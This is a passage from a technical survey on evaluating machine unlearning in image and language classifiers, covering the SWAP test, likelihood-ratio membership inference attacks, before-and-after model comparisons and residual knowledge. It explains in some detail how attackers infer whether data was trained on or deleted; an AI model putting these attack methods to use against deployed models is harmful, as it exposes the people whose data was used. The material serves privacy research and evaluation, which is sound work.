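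Lanyon et al. (2025) say that tests of unlearning commonly use a single training seed, and recommend using several. They compared running an unlearning method eleven times on one trained model with running it once on each of eleven models trained with different seeds. Only the second approach captures the randomness of the original training. By that standard, three models per split is better than usual but still few.

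### Errors that push the advantage up

The absolute value in the SWAP test makes a very good method look slightly worse than it is, by an amount that depends on the noise.

Suppose a method is perfect and the SWAP test has a standard error of 0.016. The signed gap is as likely to be negative as positive, but its absolute value averages about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.013. Repeating the test on more pairs and averaging the absolute values would still give 0.013, but more precisely. The evaluator therefore has to average the signed gaps over all the pairs before taking the absolute value, as in the definition.

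Choosing the strongest attack adds to this. If four attacks each have an independent chance error of that size, the largest of the four absolute values averages about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.023. The perfect method would then get a Quality of about 0.977. Attacks on the same models tend to have similar errors, so the actual Quality would be between 0.977 and 0.987. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the attack on some pairs of splits and measuring its advantage on others.

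These corrections matter little for a method that scores 0.6 but a lot for comparisons near the top of the scale. At ε = 50, five of the six approximate methods and the no-unlearning baseline all score between 0.972 and 0.980.

### The no-unlearning control

An advantage near zero can mean either that the unlearning worked or that the attacks could not have found the data in the first place. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by running the same attacks on the model before any unlearning, as a control. For example, fine-tuning the final layer at ε = 50 gives a Quality of 0.973, but the control already scores 0.972. Without the control, an evaluator might reasonably credit the unlearning for the high score.

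Every method scored at least 0.976 on MNIST, while most scored below 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Tu and colleagues conclude that MNIST is the easiest dataset to unlearn. But their comparison across datasets doesn't include a control model that has unlearned nothing, and such a model would probably have scored very well on MNIST. Yeom and colleagues' attack had an advantage of only about 0.02 on an MNIST model that had unlearned nothing, against about 0.85 on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning the final layer, which did no better than doing nothing in the main experiment, scored 0.977 on MNIST. A simpler reading is that the MNIST models contained very little information that the attacks could detect, so we can learn almost nothing from the experiment about how well any of the methods removed it.

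The control also gives a better idea of how much a method achieved. Dividing its advantage by the control's and subtracting from 1 gives the share of the detectable difference that it removed:

$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Adv}(\text{method})}{\mathrm{Adv}(\text{no unlearning})}$$

SSD without private training removed 1 − 0.112/0.413, or 73%, of the control's advantage. Fisher forgetting removed 30%, SalUn 25% and gradient ascent 10%, and the two final-layer methods removed nothing. The 10% describes gradient ascent much more accurately than its Quality of 0.628, which suggests that the method is more than halfway to complete unlearning. The ratio is useful only when the control has a clear advantage. At ε = 50 the control's advantage is 0.028, and an error of 0.01 in either the method's or the control's advantage would change the share by about a third.

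Even a good control tests the attacks only on an unaltered model. An unlearning method can shift the model's confidence to a range where the old cutoffs no longer work, which lowers the advantage even though the forget set is still distinguishable. SSD's AUC of 0.756 may be an example. An evaluator can check for this by refitting the attack to models unlearned with the same method, using data from outside the game, before running the SWAP test.

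## Stronger adversaries and adversaries who see more

The attacks that Tu and colleagues used to estimate Unlearning Quality were fairly simple, and each applied the same rule to every image. An adversary can do better by fitting a separate rule to each example or by judging many examples together. The game does not allow access to the model from before unlearning. An adversary with that access can do better still, and even retraining fails against it.

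### A separate rule for each example

Some photographs are easy to classify. A model that never trained on a plain picture of a ship may still be 97% confident that it shows a ship, but only 73% confident about an odd one. An attack with a single cutoff at 90% will label the first picture a member and the second a non-member, whether or not the model trained on them.

In the *likelihood-ratio attack*, which Nicholas Carlini and five co-authors published in 2022, the attacker instead estimates what is normal for each example. The attacker trains many shadow models with the example and many without it, then checks which group the target model resembles more. Hayes and colleagues adapted this attack to unlearning as U-LiRA. As in the later audit of certified guarantees, the attacker fits one bell curve to models that unlearned a photograph and another to models that never trained on it, then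 compares the heights of the two curves at the target model's value. Before fitting the curves, the attacker converts each model's confidence p in the correct label to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that a bell curve fits the values better.

If the heights are h₁ for the "unlearned" curve and h₀ for the "never trained" curve, the estimated probability that the photograph was forgotten is

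$$\frac{h_1}{h_1 + h_0}$$

Suppose the converted confidence averages 2.0 in models that unlearned the photograph and 1.0 in models that never trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. A target model with a confidence of 86% has a converted value of about 1.82. The first group's curve is about 3.5 times as high there as the second's, so the probability that the target unlearned the photograph is 0.78, and the attack outputs "forgotten". If both curves are accurate, no other test based on this confidence can detect unlearning more often at the same false-alarm rate.

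In the game of Tu and colleagues, this is still a weak adversary because it calls the oracle only once. The SWAP test handles its separate rule for each example correctly, even though such a rule resembles the lookup table that defeats two random splits. As long as the shadow models don't depend on the split being scored, the attack responds to a retrained model in the same way in both halves of the test, so its outputs cancel.

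Hayes and colleagues tested the attack on 256 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier, each with 200 images from one class, and used half of the resulting 10,240 models as shadow models and half as targets. For comparison, they ran a simpler attack that fits one rule to all images. The simpler attack had an advantage because they trained it on labelled outputs from the same model it then attacked.

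Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The two most successful unlearning methods were SCRUB, which trains the model to move away from its old predictions on the forget set while keeping them on the retain set, and ℓ₁-sparse unlearning, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many parameters towards zero. Against these methods, the simpler attack's accuracy fell below 55%, an advantage of less than 0.10. U-LiRA's advantage was two to three times as large. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a simpler attack may be enough to choose a method, even if it overstates how well every method unlearns.

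They also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on about 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 handmade ones, which were random strings, invented private facts and false answers. They then unlearned one kind of handmade example at a time. With one of the two unlearning methods, fine-tuning on the remaining data, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private facts or the false answers. For the random strings, unlearning worked best after two passes over the data. After that, the attack's accuracy rose again because the loss on the strings had become large enough to reveal that they had been unlearned.

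Unlike in the game, the "never trained" shadow and target models in the language experiment had not been through any unlearning. The attack could therefore succeed by detecting general side effects of unlearning, like the rounded confidences described earlier, and some of the 80% may have nothing to do with the forgotten examples. All the models in the CIFAR-10 experiment had been through unlearning, so those results apply more directly to the game.

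Whether a particular person is exposed also depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues tested one image on 100 models that had all unlearned it and differed only in the order of their training data. The estimated probability that the image had been unlearned averaged above 0.9, but the attack failed to detect the unlearning in ten models.

Designing an unlearning method that defeats this attack is hard. Hayes and colleagues tried one that stopped unlearning a random string once its probability under the model fell below the average for models that had never trained on it. The probabilities of many strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to give every random string a low probability. The attack was still more than 75% accurate.

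### Exposed individuals behind a low average

An average can hide many outliers as easily as one. If an attack identifies 50 of the hospital's 5,000 unlearned scans with certainty but can't tell the other 4,950 from unseen scans, its advantage with one oracle call is only 0.01. An evaluator could easily mistake an advantage that small for sampling error, even though 50 patients are completely exposed.

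Two attacks with the same advantage can also pose very different risks. One attack might answer "forgotten" for 55% of the forget set and 45% of the test set, and another for 10% of the forget set and none of the test set. Both have an advantage of 0.10. The first attack's "forgotten" answers are right only 55% of the time, so they are weak evidence about any one person, while the second attack's are always right.

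For this reason, many researchers report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The evaluator makes the attack so strict that it wrongly flags only, say, 1% of unseen examples, and then measures the share of forgotten examples that it flags. After perfect unlearning the two rates are equal. In the hospital's case, the attack flags all 50 exposed scans and flags the others as often as it flags unseen scans:

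| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.99% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 |

The exposed patients stand out more clearly as the allowed false-positive rate falls, but the evaluator needs more unseen examples to set the cutoff. With 5,000 unseen scans, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to five false alarms, and a rate of 0.01% corresponds to an average of 0.5.

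Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, used this measure and also changed which examples the attack targets. They argue that randomly chosen examples make unlearning look safer than it is, because models don't memorise most examples strongly. In their game, the adversary chooses a set of targets, the challenger unlearns those that were in the training data, and the adversary must tell the unlearned targets from those that were never in the training data.

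Their attack, RULI, also uses likelihood ratios. It fits smooth curves of any shape, whereas U-LiRA assumes bell curves, an assumption that can fail when unlearning leaves an example with two typical levels of confidence. RULI also puts all its shadow models through unlearning, including those that never trained on the target. To find vulnerable targets, Naderloui and colleagues ran an ordinary likelihood-ratio attack on normally trained models and picked the 600 images it identified most easily. They mixed these with 600 images that were hard to identify.

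The table shows RULI's results on CIFAR-10, with the true-positive rate (TPR) measured at a false-positive rate of 1%. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Accuracy, random targets | TPR, random targets | Accuracy, vulnerable targets | TPR, vulnerable targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁-sparse | 48% | 1% | 53.4% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 51.8% | 3% | 68.3% | 8.5% |
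| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 54.8% | 7% | 68.5% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 52.8% | 4% | 72.4% | 18.5% |

SCRUB and gradient ascent look about equally good by accuracy on the vulnerable targets, but at the strict cutoff the attack identifies almost three times as many images after gradient ascent. These figures come from a single run with a few hundred images per group, so a 1% false-alarm rate means only a handful of false alarms, and the smaller differences may be noise.

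Vulnerable images were usually more exposed when the challenger unlearned them together with easy ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this is because each unlearning step averages over a batch, which makes it too small for the images the model memorised most. Most real deletion requests probably mix the two kinds.

A second experiment, averaged over ten runs, tested the effects of the attack and the targets separately. Against SCRUB, Naderloui and colleagues' own version of U-LiRA detected 1.1% of random targets from one class at the strict cutoff. Switching to RULI raised this to 1.7%, while keeping U-LiRA but switching to vulnerable targets raised it to 8.6%. Making both changes raised it to 11.8%, so most of the increase came from the choice of targets.

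The sensitivity distribution in the game of Tu and colleagues lets an evaluator make the same change. If the evaluator puts all the weight on the vulnerable examples before the split, the oracle returns only those examples, and the adversary's advantage against retraining is still exactly zero. The resulting score reflects the risk to the most vulnerable people and is of little use for judging a typical request.

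Naderloui and colleagues also measured how easily an adversary can tell an unlearned model's output on a forgotten example from the output of a model that never trained on it. For ℓ₁-sparse unlearning, the attack was right 81.1% of the time on this task, but only 54.4% of the time when it had to tell forgotten images from unseen ones on the unlearned model. The unlearned model is clearly different from a retrained one, but an adversary can learn little from the difference about which images it forgot.

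### Judging many examples together

Attacks on single examples ignore any evidence that is spread thinly over a group. Tu and colleagues allowed for strong adversaries that use relations among examples, but knew of no such attack. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* supplies something close to one, the *split-half dependence test*, which gives a single verdict on a whole set of examples:

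1. Split the set at random into two halves of n examples each, and record the model's output, or the activations in its second-to-last layer, for every example.
2. Measure the statistical dependence between the two halves.
3. Shuffle the second half 200 times and repeat the measurement each time, which gives a distribution of values.
4. Do the same for a reference set from the retain set and another from the test set.
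5. If the distribution is closer to the one for the retained examples, conclude that the model still treats the set as training data. Otherwise, conclude that it does not.

The measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH)$$

K is a table of the similarity between each pair of outputs in the first half, from near 0 for very different outputs to 1 for identical ones. L is the same table for the second half. H subtracts averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal. The result is large when the patterns in the two tables match.

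The paper's explanation for why this should reveal training data is that every training example leaves a trace in the parameters, and both halves of a training set share these traces. A short calculation suggests a different explanation. The pairing between the two halves is arbitrary to begin with, and shuffling destroys whatever match it had. If k and l are the average similarities in the two tables, the average of HSIC over all possible shuffles is

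$$\frac{n^2(1-k)(1-l)}{(n-1)^3}$$

This depends only on how similar the outputs are within each half. The test therefore probably detects that a model's outputs are more spread out for examples it trained on, perhaps because the model separates their classes more sharply. This greater spread is still useful evidence of training, but it isn't dependence between the halves.

The test works better on larger sets. The table gives the test's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for deciding whether a set was in a retrained model's training data. The forget set was 10% of the training data. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and always answering "training data" would score about 0.67.

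| Dataset and model | 400 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AllCNN is a smaller network than ResNet-18, and on it the test needs about 2,000 examples to be of much use.

On CIFAR-10, a confidence-based membership attack had a success rate of 0.30 against both retraining and Unroll, an approximate unlearning method, so Unroll looked as good as retraining. The split-half test, applied to the model's final outputs, classed 87% of sets drawn from the forget set as unseen after retraining but only 3% after Unroll. The figure was 84% for random relabelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, and 52% for SalUn.

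If the test also classifies about 87% of truly unseen sets as unseen when the model comes from Unroll, an adversary that ran it on 1,000 examples from the oracle would have an advantage of roughly 0.84 on that split. Unroll would then fail the game against this adversary after passing against a weaker one. The test can't replace attacks on single examples, though, because one exposed patient among 1,000 would hardly change its result.

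*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* contrasts its approach with the game of Tu and colleagues. The game requires many models trained on different splits of the dataset, while the split-half test splits only the set under examination and runs on the deployed model itself. This is a practical advantage for a hospital that wants to check a deletion it has already made. (The paper also describes the game as comparing unlearned models with retrained ones over adversarially chosen splits, but the splits are random and the adversary never has to recognise a retrained model.)

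The drawback of the split-half test is that it doesn't guarantee retrained models a score of zero. It failed retraining on 13% of sets, and a poor choice of reference sets can make it unusable. An evaluator with enough computing power could get the benefits of both tests by using the split-half test as the adversary in a SWAP test, where its errors on retrained models would cancel.

### Attacks trained on the wrong comparison

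Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to any use of membership attacks on unlearned models. A typical attack learns to tell members from non-members, but an unlearned example is neither, because the model was trained on it and then, in many methods, updated in the opposite direction. If the attack classes the example as a non-member, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model has forgotten it.

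For example, suppose members have a loss of about 0.1, unseen examples about 1, and unlearned examples about 4. An attack trained on the first two groups learns to label an example "non-member" whenever its loss is above 0.4. It therefore labels all the unlearned examples "non-member", although their loss of 4 makes them easy to distinguish from unseen examples.

The game offers some protection because it compares the attack's outputs on the forget set with its outputs on the test set. If the attack labels all of the forget set and 80% of the test set "non-member", its advantage is 0.20. But a cutoff between 1 and 4 could have brought the advantage close to 1, so the mismatch still hides most of the leak.

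Sun and colleagues support the objection with a theorem that puts an upper limit on the attack's error. The limit rises as the attack's training data become less like the unlearned examples. They conclude that the error is unavoidable, but that conclusion is too strong, because the error can stay low even when the limit rises.

U-LiRA and RULI already avoid this mismatch because their shadow models run the unlearning algorithm. In the example above, an attacker using either method would learn from the shadow models that a loss of 4 means "forgotten". The attacker has to know the unlearning algorithm and its settings, which an evaluator would know but an outsider may not.

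Sun and colleagues included RULI in their experiments, where it did worse than their own method, but the comparison is inconclusive. They tested each method on retrained models and scored it by the share of the forget set it classed as non-members, so the correct score was 100%. RULI scored between 73% and 90% in the six settings they highlight. However, they set the cutoffs for attacks of the likelihood-ratio type on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, which seems to bring back the mismatch that RULI's design avoids. Also, forgotten and unseen examples look the same after retraining, so an attack built to separate them can do no better than chance.

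Their alternative needs no shadow models. It treats the model's outputs on the forget set as a mixture of its outputs on members and on non-members, and estimates the share ρ that resembles non-members:

$$\text{forget set} \approx (1 - \rho)\,\text{members} + \rho\,\text{non-members}$$

The better of their two versions gave retrained models a ρ of 90% to 94% in the same six settings. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and 5% of the data forgotten, retraining scored 90%, SCRUB 76%, fine-tuning 63% and Fisher forgetting 33%. This way of ranking methods takes little compute and is fairly stable. But it shares the weakness that Sun and colleagues see in membership attacks, because it describes unlearned examples only in terms of members and non-members. For example, if members have losses near 0.1 and non-members have losses near 1, no mixture of the two resembles a group of unlearned examples with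 losses near 4.

### The model before and after unlearning

All the adversaries so far have access only to the unlearned model. But anyone who used a public model before the unlearning may have saved its outputs, and a company may keep old versions available. An adversary with both versions can compare them.

Suppose a hospital's model is 99% confident about a patient's scan before unlearning and 70% confident afterwards. If the scan had never been in the training data, the confidence would probably have been near 70% both times. The drop suggests that the hospital trained on the scan and later removed it. Perfect unlearning doesn't prevent this inference, since retraining without the scan produces the same kind of drop.

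The symmetry proof that retraining has zero advantage fails when the adversary also sees the original model, because that model depends on R and F in one split and on R and T in the other. Zero grounding therefore holds only for an adversary that sees just the final model.

In the two-set game, an adversary with the original model can tell the forget set from the test set without using the unlearned model. An ordinary membership attack on the original model can do this because only the forget set was in its training data. In Tu and colleagues' main experiment, the attacks had an advantage of 0.413 against the model with no unlearning. An adversary with access to that model would have at least this advantage against every unlearning method, including retraining.

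The second model matters when the adversary also wants to tell deleted examples from retained ones. The fact that an example was deleted can itself be sensitive, for instance if it reveals that a patient withdrew consent. The three-way game of Fu and colleagues tests whether the adversary can make this distinction. The challenger draws the example from the forget set, the retain set or unseen data with equal probability, so a random guess is right a third of the time.

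Their attack uses the confidence in the correct label before and after unlearning. In one version it takes the difference and the sum of the two values, and simple numbers show why it needs both:

| Example | Before | After | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Forgotten | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.69 |
| Unseen | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.40 |

The difference identifies the forgotten example, and the sum separates the other two. In practice the three groups overlap, so the attacker trains a small neural network on outputs from shadow models to tell them apart.

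For a ResNet-18, the F1 scores for recognising forgotten examples were as follows, in percent. SISA is an exact method that partitions the training data in advance. CINIC-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 79.7 | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| SISA | 85.5 | 63.7 | 96.5 |
| ℓ₁-sparse | 76.7 | 59.5 | 90.2 |
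| SCRUB | 70.7 | 49.3 | 85.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 67.8 | 51.9 | 78.3 |

The two exact methods usually expose deletions more than the approximate ones do. Fu and colleagues explain that approximate methods leave some of the forget set's influence in place, so forgotten examples change less and are easier to confuse with retained ones. Incomplete removal can therefore look safer against this adversary, the reverse of what happens when the adversary sees only the final model.

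### Leaks about the data that stays

The oracle in the game of Tu and colleagues never returns a retained example, so unlearning can score perfectly and still harm the people whose data stay in the model. Hayes and colleagues found signs of such harm even with access to only the unlearned model. After unlearning with NegGrad+, U-LiRA's confidence in membership rose for nearly 70% of the retained images they examined. They suggest that further training on the retain set makes the model overfit to it.

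Fu and colleagues report a similar effect with retraining. On CIFAR-10, an older attack correctly classified 80% of retained images as members before unlearning and over 90% afterwards (two tables give 91% and 93% for the same test). They measured accuracy only on retained images, so part of the rise could come from the attack classifying images as members more often, whether or not they were.

In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the attacker request the deletion of 5% of the training data, then use the models from before and after the deletion to find out which other examples are in the training data. The models' confidence barely changes on retained examples, because both models have memorised them, but it changes more on unseen examples. The attack fits one bell curve to the changes for retained examples and another to the changes for unseen examples, then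 checks which curve fits the target better.

They compared this with the same likelihood-ratio method applied to only one model's confidence. The unlearning method was retraining, and half of the test examples were members.

| Dataset and model | Original model only | Retrained model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
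| SVHN, AllCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

Xue and colleagues call the extra information the *privacy knowledge gain*. It is the mutual information between membership and both models' outputs, minus that between membership and one model's outputs. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They state a theorem that the gain is positive exactly when unlearning changes the model's behaviour differently for members and non-members. The proof also requires the change to contain information that the single model's outputs lack, but they omit this condition from the theorem.

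The CIFAR-10 results may overstate the danger. After retraining without 5% of the data, the ResNet-18's accuracy on unseen images fell from 81% to 67%. Xue and colleagues attribute this drop to the network's complexity, but it is surprisingly large for the removal of so little data, and something else may have differed between the two training runs. A general drop in accuracy would make confidence on unseen images change more, which would make the attack easier. On SVHN, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and having both models still raised the attack's accuracy by about 12 points over having one.

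The attacker's extra evidence comes from the original model, so better unlearning can't close this leak. The available defences instead limit what the original model reveals. Xue and colleagues found that training with differential privacy reduced their attack's accuracy to 51–53% when the unlearning method was retraining, but the models lost 33 to 43 percentage points of accuracy on unseen data. Fu and colleagues tried differential privacy, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), and returning only the predicted label. All three weakened their attack, and dropout gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

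## From near-zero advantage to removed data

Suppose an evaluator had solved every problem of measurement and knew that no efficient adversary has an advantage above 0.001 against a hospital's unlearning algorithm. It is tempting to conclude that the hospital has removed the withdrawn scans, but that conclusion takes four steps:

1. The unlearned model doesn't reveal whether the hospital trained it on the forget set F or the test set T.
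2. So the unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one.
3. So no information from F remains in it.
4. So the model that the hospital now uses has forgotten the scans.

A near-zero advantage establishes the first claim. Each of the others can be false even when the advantage is exactly zero.

### What a near-zero advantage rules out

An adversary with an advantage of 0.001 is right 50.05% of the time when F and T are equally likely. Keeping advantages this small limits data extraction as well as membership attacks. Suppose someone could efficiently extract complete scans from the unlearned model. An adversary could run the extraction, call the oracle many times, and answer "forget set" whenever a returned scan matched an extracted one. This adversary would have a large advantage, because the extraction could produce scans from F but not from T, which the model never had access to. So if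 every efficient adversary's advantage is below 0.001, an efficient extraction method can work only very rarely.

The limit covers only the kind of adversary the evaluator considered. An adversary with more oracle calls, or with access to the parameters or the original model, might still have a much larger advantage.

### A model that always gives the same answer

Suppose the hospital trains its model normally, but its unlearning algorithm discards that model and returns one that answers "healthy" to every scan. The algorithm returns the same model whether the hospital trained on F or on T, so no adversary can do better than guessing, as with the earlier model that answers "ship" to every photograph. Yet anyone could tell this model from a retrained one by submitting a few scans of sick patients.

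Real methods can approach this extreme by adding noise. In the CIFAR-100 audit, extra noise in the Hessian-based update hid the leak but destroyed most of the model's accuracy.

Certified removal excludes the constant model if the definition compares unlearning with ordinary retraining, as Tu and colleagues' version does. The broader definition in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* requires only that the unlearned model resemble the output of some reference algorithm that receives the retain set but not the forget set. An algorithm that ignores the retain set and always returns the "healthy" model is a valid reference, so the constant model satisfies this definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

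The constant model is not useful. A theorem in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) shows that independence from the removed data, combined with a condition on utility, restores an approximate guarantee of similarity to retraining. The utility condition has to be stronger than equal accuracy, which would exclude the constant model but would not make two models equivalent. Two classifiers that are both right on 85% of images can still disagree on as many as 30% of them.

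### Closer to retraining or to the original

An evaluator could instead test directly whether the unlearned models match retrained ones. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, argue that this standard is too strict. Retraining with a different batch size or for fewer steps produces a somewhat different distribution of models, even though the forget set is still excluded.

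They showed the problem by removing ten randomly chosen images from the training data of a CIFAR-10 image classifier. A *two-sample test* takes samples from two distributions and rejects the claim that they match if the samples differ too much. With three of their four statistics, the test rejected every method in every trial, including two kinds of retraining that differed from the reference only in their settings. When they allowed a small difference, corresponding to ε = 0.1 in a certificate, the test still rejected both kinds of retraining more often than it rejected pruning, SSD or training on random labels.

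Ribero and colleagues therefore propose a *three-sample test*, which also uses the original models. It rejects the unlearning method if the unlearned models are closer to the original models than to the retrained ones. The test measures distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the samples at once. The table shows how often each test rejected each method.

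| Method | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 10% | 100% |
| SSD | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining with half as many steps | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining with another batch size | 40% | 0% |

The results for pruning and SSD can both be right, even though they look contradictory, because removing ten images from a dataset of 50,000 barely changes a model. An unlearned model can therefore be close to the retrained models and even closer to the original ones. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of the unlearning methods and warn against treating the table as a ranking.

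The three-sample test makes a more sensible comparison than the two-sample test, but it is easy to pass. Suppose the original model is 99% confident about a forgotten image and a retrained model is 70% confident. An unlearned model with 84% confidence is slightly closer to the retrained model, so it passes after moving only a little more than half the way. A ruined model with 10% confidence also passes, because it is 60 points from the retrained model and 89 from the original. Like the game, the test therefore needs a separate check that the model is still useful.

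Exact equivalence to retraining may also be impossible. Ribero and colleagues cite a result by Yu et al. (2025) that gradient-based unlearning can't match retraining if it ignores the path the original training took. If so, an unlearning method whose result differs from retraining has not necessarily failed, and it makes more sense to ask whether the difference contains any information from the forget set.

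### An encrypted copy of the forget set

A model can contain every scan in the forget set and still defeat every efficient adversary. Suppose the hospital's unlearning algorithm works like this:

1. It retrains the model on the retain set.
2. It encrypts all the scans in F with a fresh secret key.
3. It attaches the encrypted file to the model's parameters, where it has no effect on the model's predictions.
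4. It gives the key to the hospital.

Anyone with the key can recover all 5,000 scans. An adversary without the key can't tell whether the file contains F or T, even if it has white-box access and can see the file. This follows from the encryption game in the first section, with F and T as the two messages.

As in the derivation of the best possible SWAP advantage, the adversary's advantage comes from two differences, each between two models with the same oracle. Here the models differ only in the encrypted file. A codebreaker could submit F and T as the two messages, attach the resulting ciphertext to a model retrained on R, and run the adversary with an oracle of its own. The codebreaker's advantage would equal the size of the difference for that oracle. If the cipher is secure, both differences are therefore close to zero, and so is the SWAP advantage.

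Unlearning Quality counts only efficient adversaries, so this algorithm scores almost exactly 1. An adversary with unlimited time could try every key until the file turned into recognisable scans, and would then win nearly every play. Certified removal doesn't limit the adversary's computing time, so this algorithm can't satisfy it with any useful ε and δ. The hospital could pass even that test by encrypting the scans with a random key as long as the data and never reusing it. The encrypted file would then be pure noise to anyone without the key, and the scans would still exist only if someone had kept the key.

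Information can also be hard to reach without deliberate encryption. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) cites several studies in which language models produced supposedly forgotten facts after adversarial prompts, translation, or a small amount of further training on unrelated text. A white-box adversary can do that training as part of its attack, so a limit on white-box advantage covers it, but a limit on black-box advantage doesn't because black-box adversaries can't change the parameters.

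### What the forget set taught the model about other data

The game also can't detect anything that the model would have learned equally well from T. Suppose the dataset has 1,200 photographs and α is 0.5, so R, F and T have 400 each. The challenger trains on the 800 photographs in R and F, and its unlearning algorithm removes every trace of the individual photographs in F but keeps the general skill that came from them. The unlearned model recognises ships as well as a typical model trained on 800 photographs, and it would have done so if F and T had changed places. The adversary therefore can't tell F from T, even though a model retrained only on R would probably be noticeably worse at recognising ships.

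Even with zero advantage on a SWAP pair, the model can keep any fact that is the same for F and T. Suppose the average brightness is 0.4 in F and 0.6 in T. An unlearning algorithm could record that the forget set's average brightness is 0.1 away from 0.5. This number comes from F, but it would be the same if the challenger had unlearned T, so it can't help the adversary tell which set was unlearned.

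Whether such leftover knowledge matters depends on why the data had to be removed. If 50 of the withdrawn scans taught the model that a certain kind of shadow on the lung is harmless, the model applies that knowledge to everyone, and it reveals nothing about the patients who withdrew. But a photographer who objects to a company profiting from her work may think the company should give up the general skill too. Leftover knowledge also matters when the aim is to correct a mistake, because a false pattern learned from F could affect F and T equally. It is less visible with uniform splits than after a request to remove a whole topic, since the retain set usually contains the same patterns.

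### Recognising slightly altered examples

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, describe a leftover of this kind that an evaluator can measure. They add a small disturbance to a forgotten image, too small for a person to notice, and check whether the unlearned model still classifies it correctly. They call the result *residual knowledge* if the unlearned model does this more often than a retrained one:

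$$r = \frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned model classifies the altered image correctly}]}{\Pr[\text{retrained model classifies the altered image correctly}]}$$

If the unlearned model correctly classifies 90 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model correctly classifies 60, r is 1.5. On CIFAR-10, with a disturbance of size 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set left about as much residual knowledge as not unlearning at all. Gradient ascent and SSD had ratios below 1 even without a disturbance, because they damaged the model's performance on the forget set. Their models misclassified 61% and 66% of the forgotten images, respectively, compared with 9.5% for the retrained model.

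Hsu and colleagues illustrate the risk with a person who leaves a payment system based on palm or face recognition. If the system keeps residual knowledge, an attacker might be able to create an altered image of that person that the system still accepts.

An adversary in the unlearning game can already look for some residual knowledge. It can alter the photograph the oracle returns, submit 100 altered copies to the model, and count the correct answers. If the model did better on altered copies of forgotten photographs than on altered copies of unseen ones, the adversary would have an advantage. But this test compares two sets of photographs on one model, whereas residual knowledge compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Suppose the unlearned model recognises 80% of altered copies, whether the photographs come from F or T, and a retrained model recognises 70% of both. Then r is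 about 1.14, but counting correct answers gives the adversary no advantage.

Much of the residual knowledge that Hsu and colleagues measured may be general skill at recognising the class. They removed half of the images in one class, so the retrained model had half as many examples of that class to learn from. An unlearned model that kept some of this skill would show residual knowledge even if it had forgotten every removed image. Computing the same ratio for unseen images of the class would help to separate general skill from memory of the removed images.

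A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the models agree, although Hsu and colleagues say it requires identical models. Each model could recognise a different half of the altered copies. The ratio would then be 1 even though the models disagreed on every copy.

They also prove that disagreement on altered images is "inevitable" in high dimensions, even for certified unlearning, but the theorem is weaker than this suggests. It puts a lower limit on the probability of disagreement, and that limit is never more than

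$$\frac{2\delta}{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 0.00003, or one chance in 32,000. The theorem also assumes that the two models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. They may do so on random noise, but two classifiers with 93% accuracy must agree on at least 86% of ordinary test images. The measurements are therefore better evidence of a problem than the proof.

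To reduce residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues fine-tune the model on the retain set while raising its loss on altered copies of forgotten images. This pushes the ratio down towards 1 or below. The developer can't target exactly 1 without the retrained model, so the unlearned model may become worse at recognising these copies than a retrained model would be.

### The original model behind a filter

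The method of Tiwary and colleagues is a practical case in which the original model stays in service after the unlearning. They want a company to be able to show a user that it acted on a deletion request, without letting outsiders discover which data it deleted. Their system uses two language models, the original one and an unlearned one. When someone asks a question, the system does the following:

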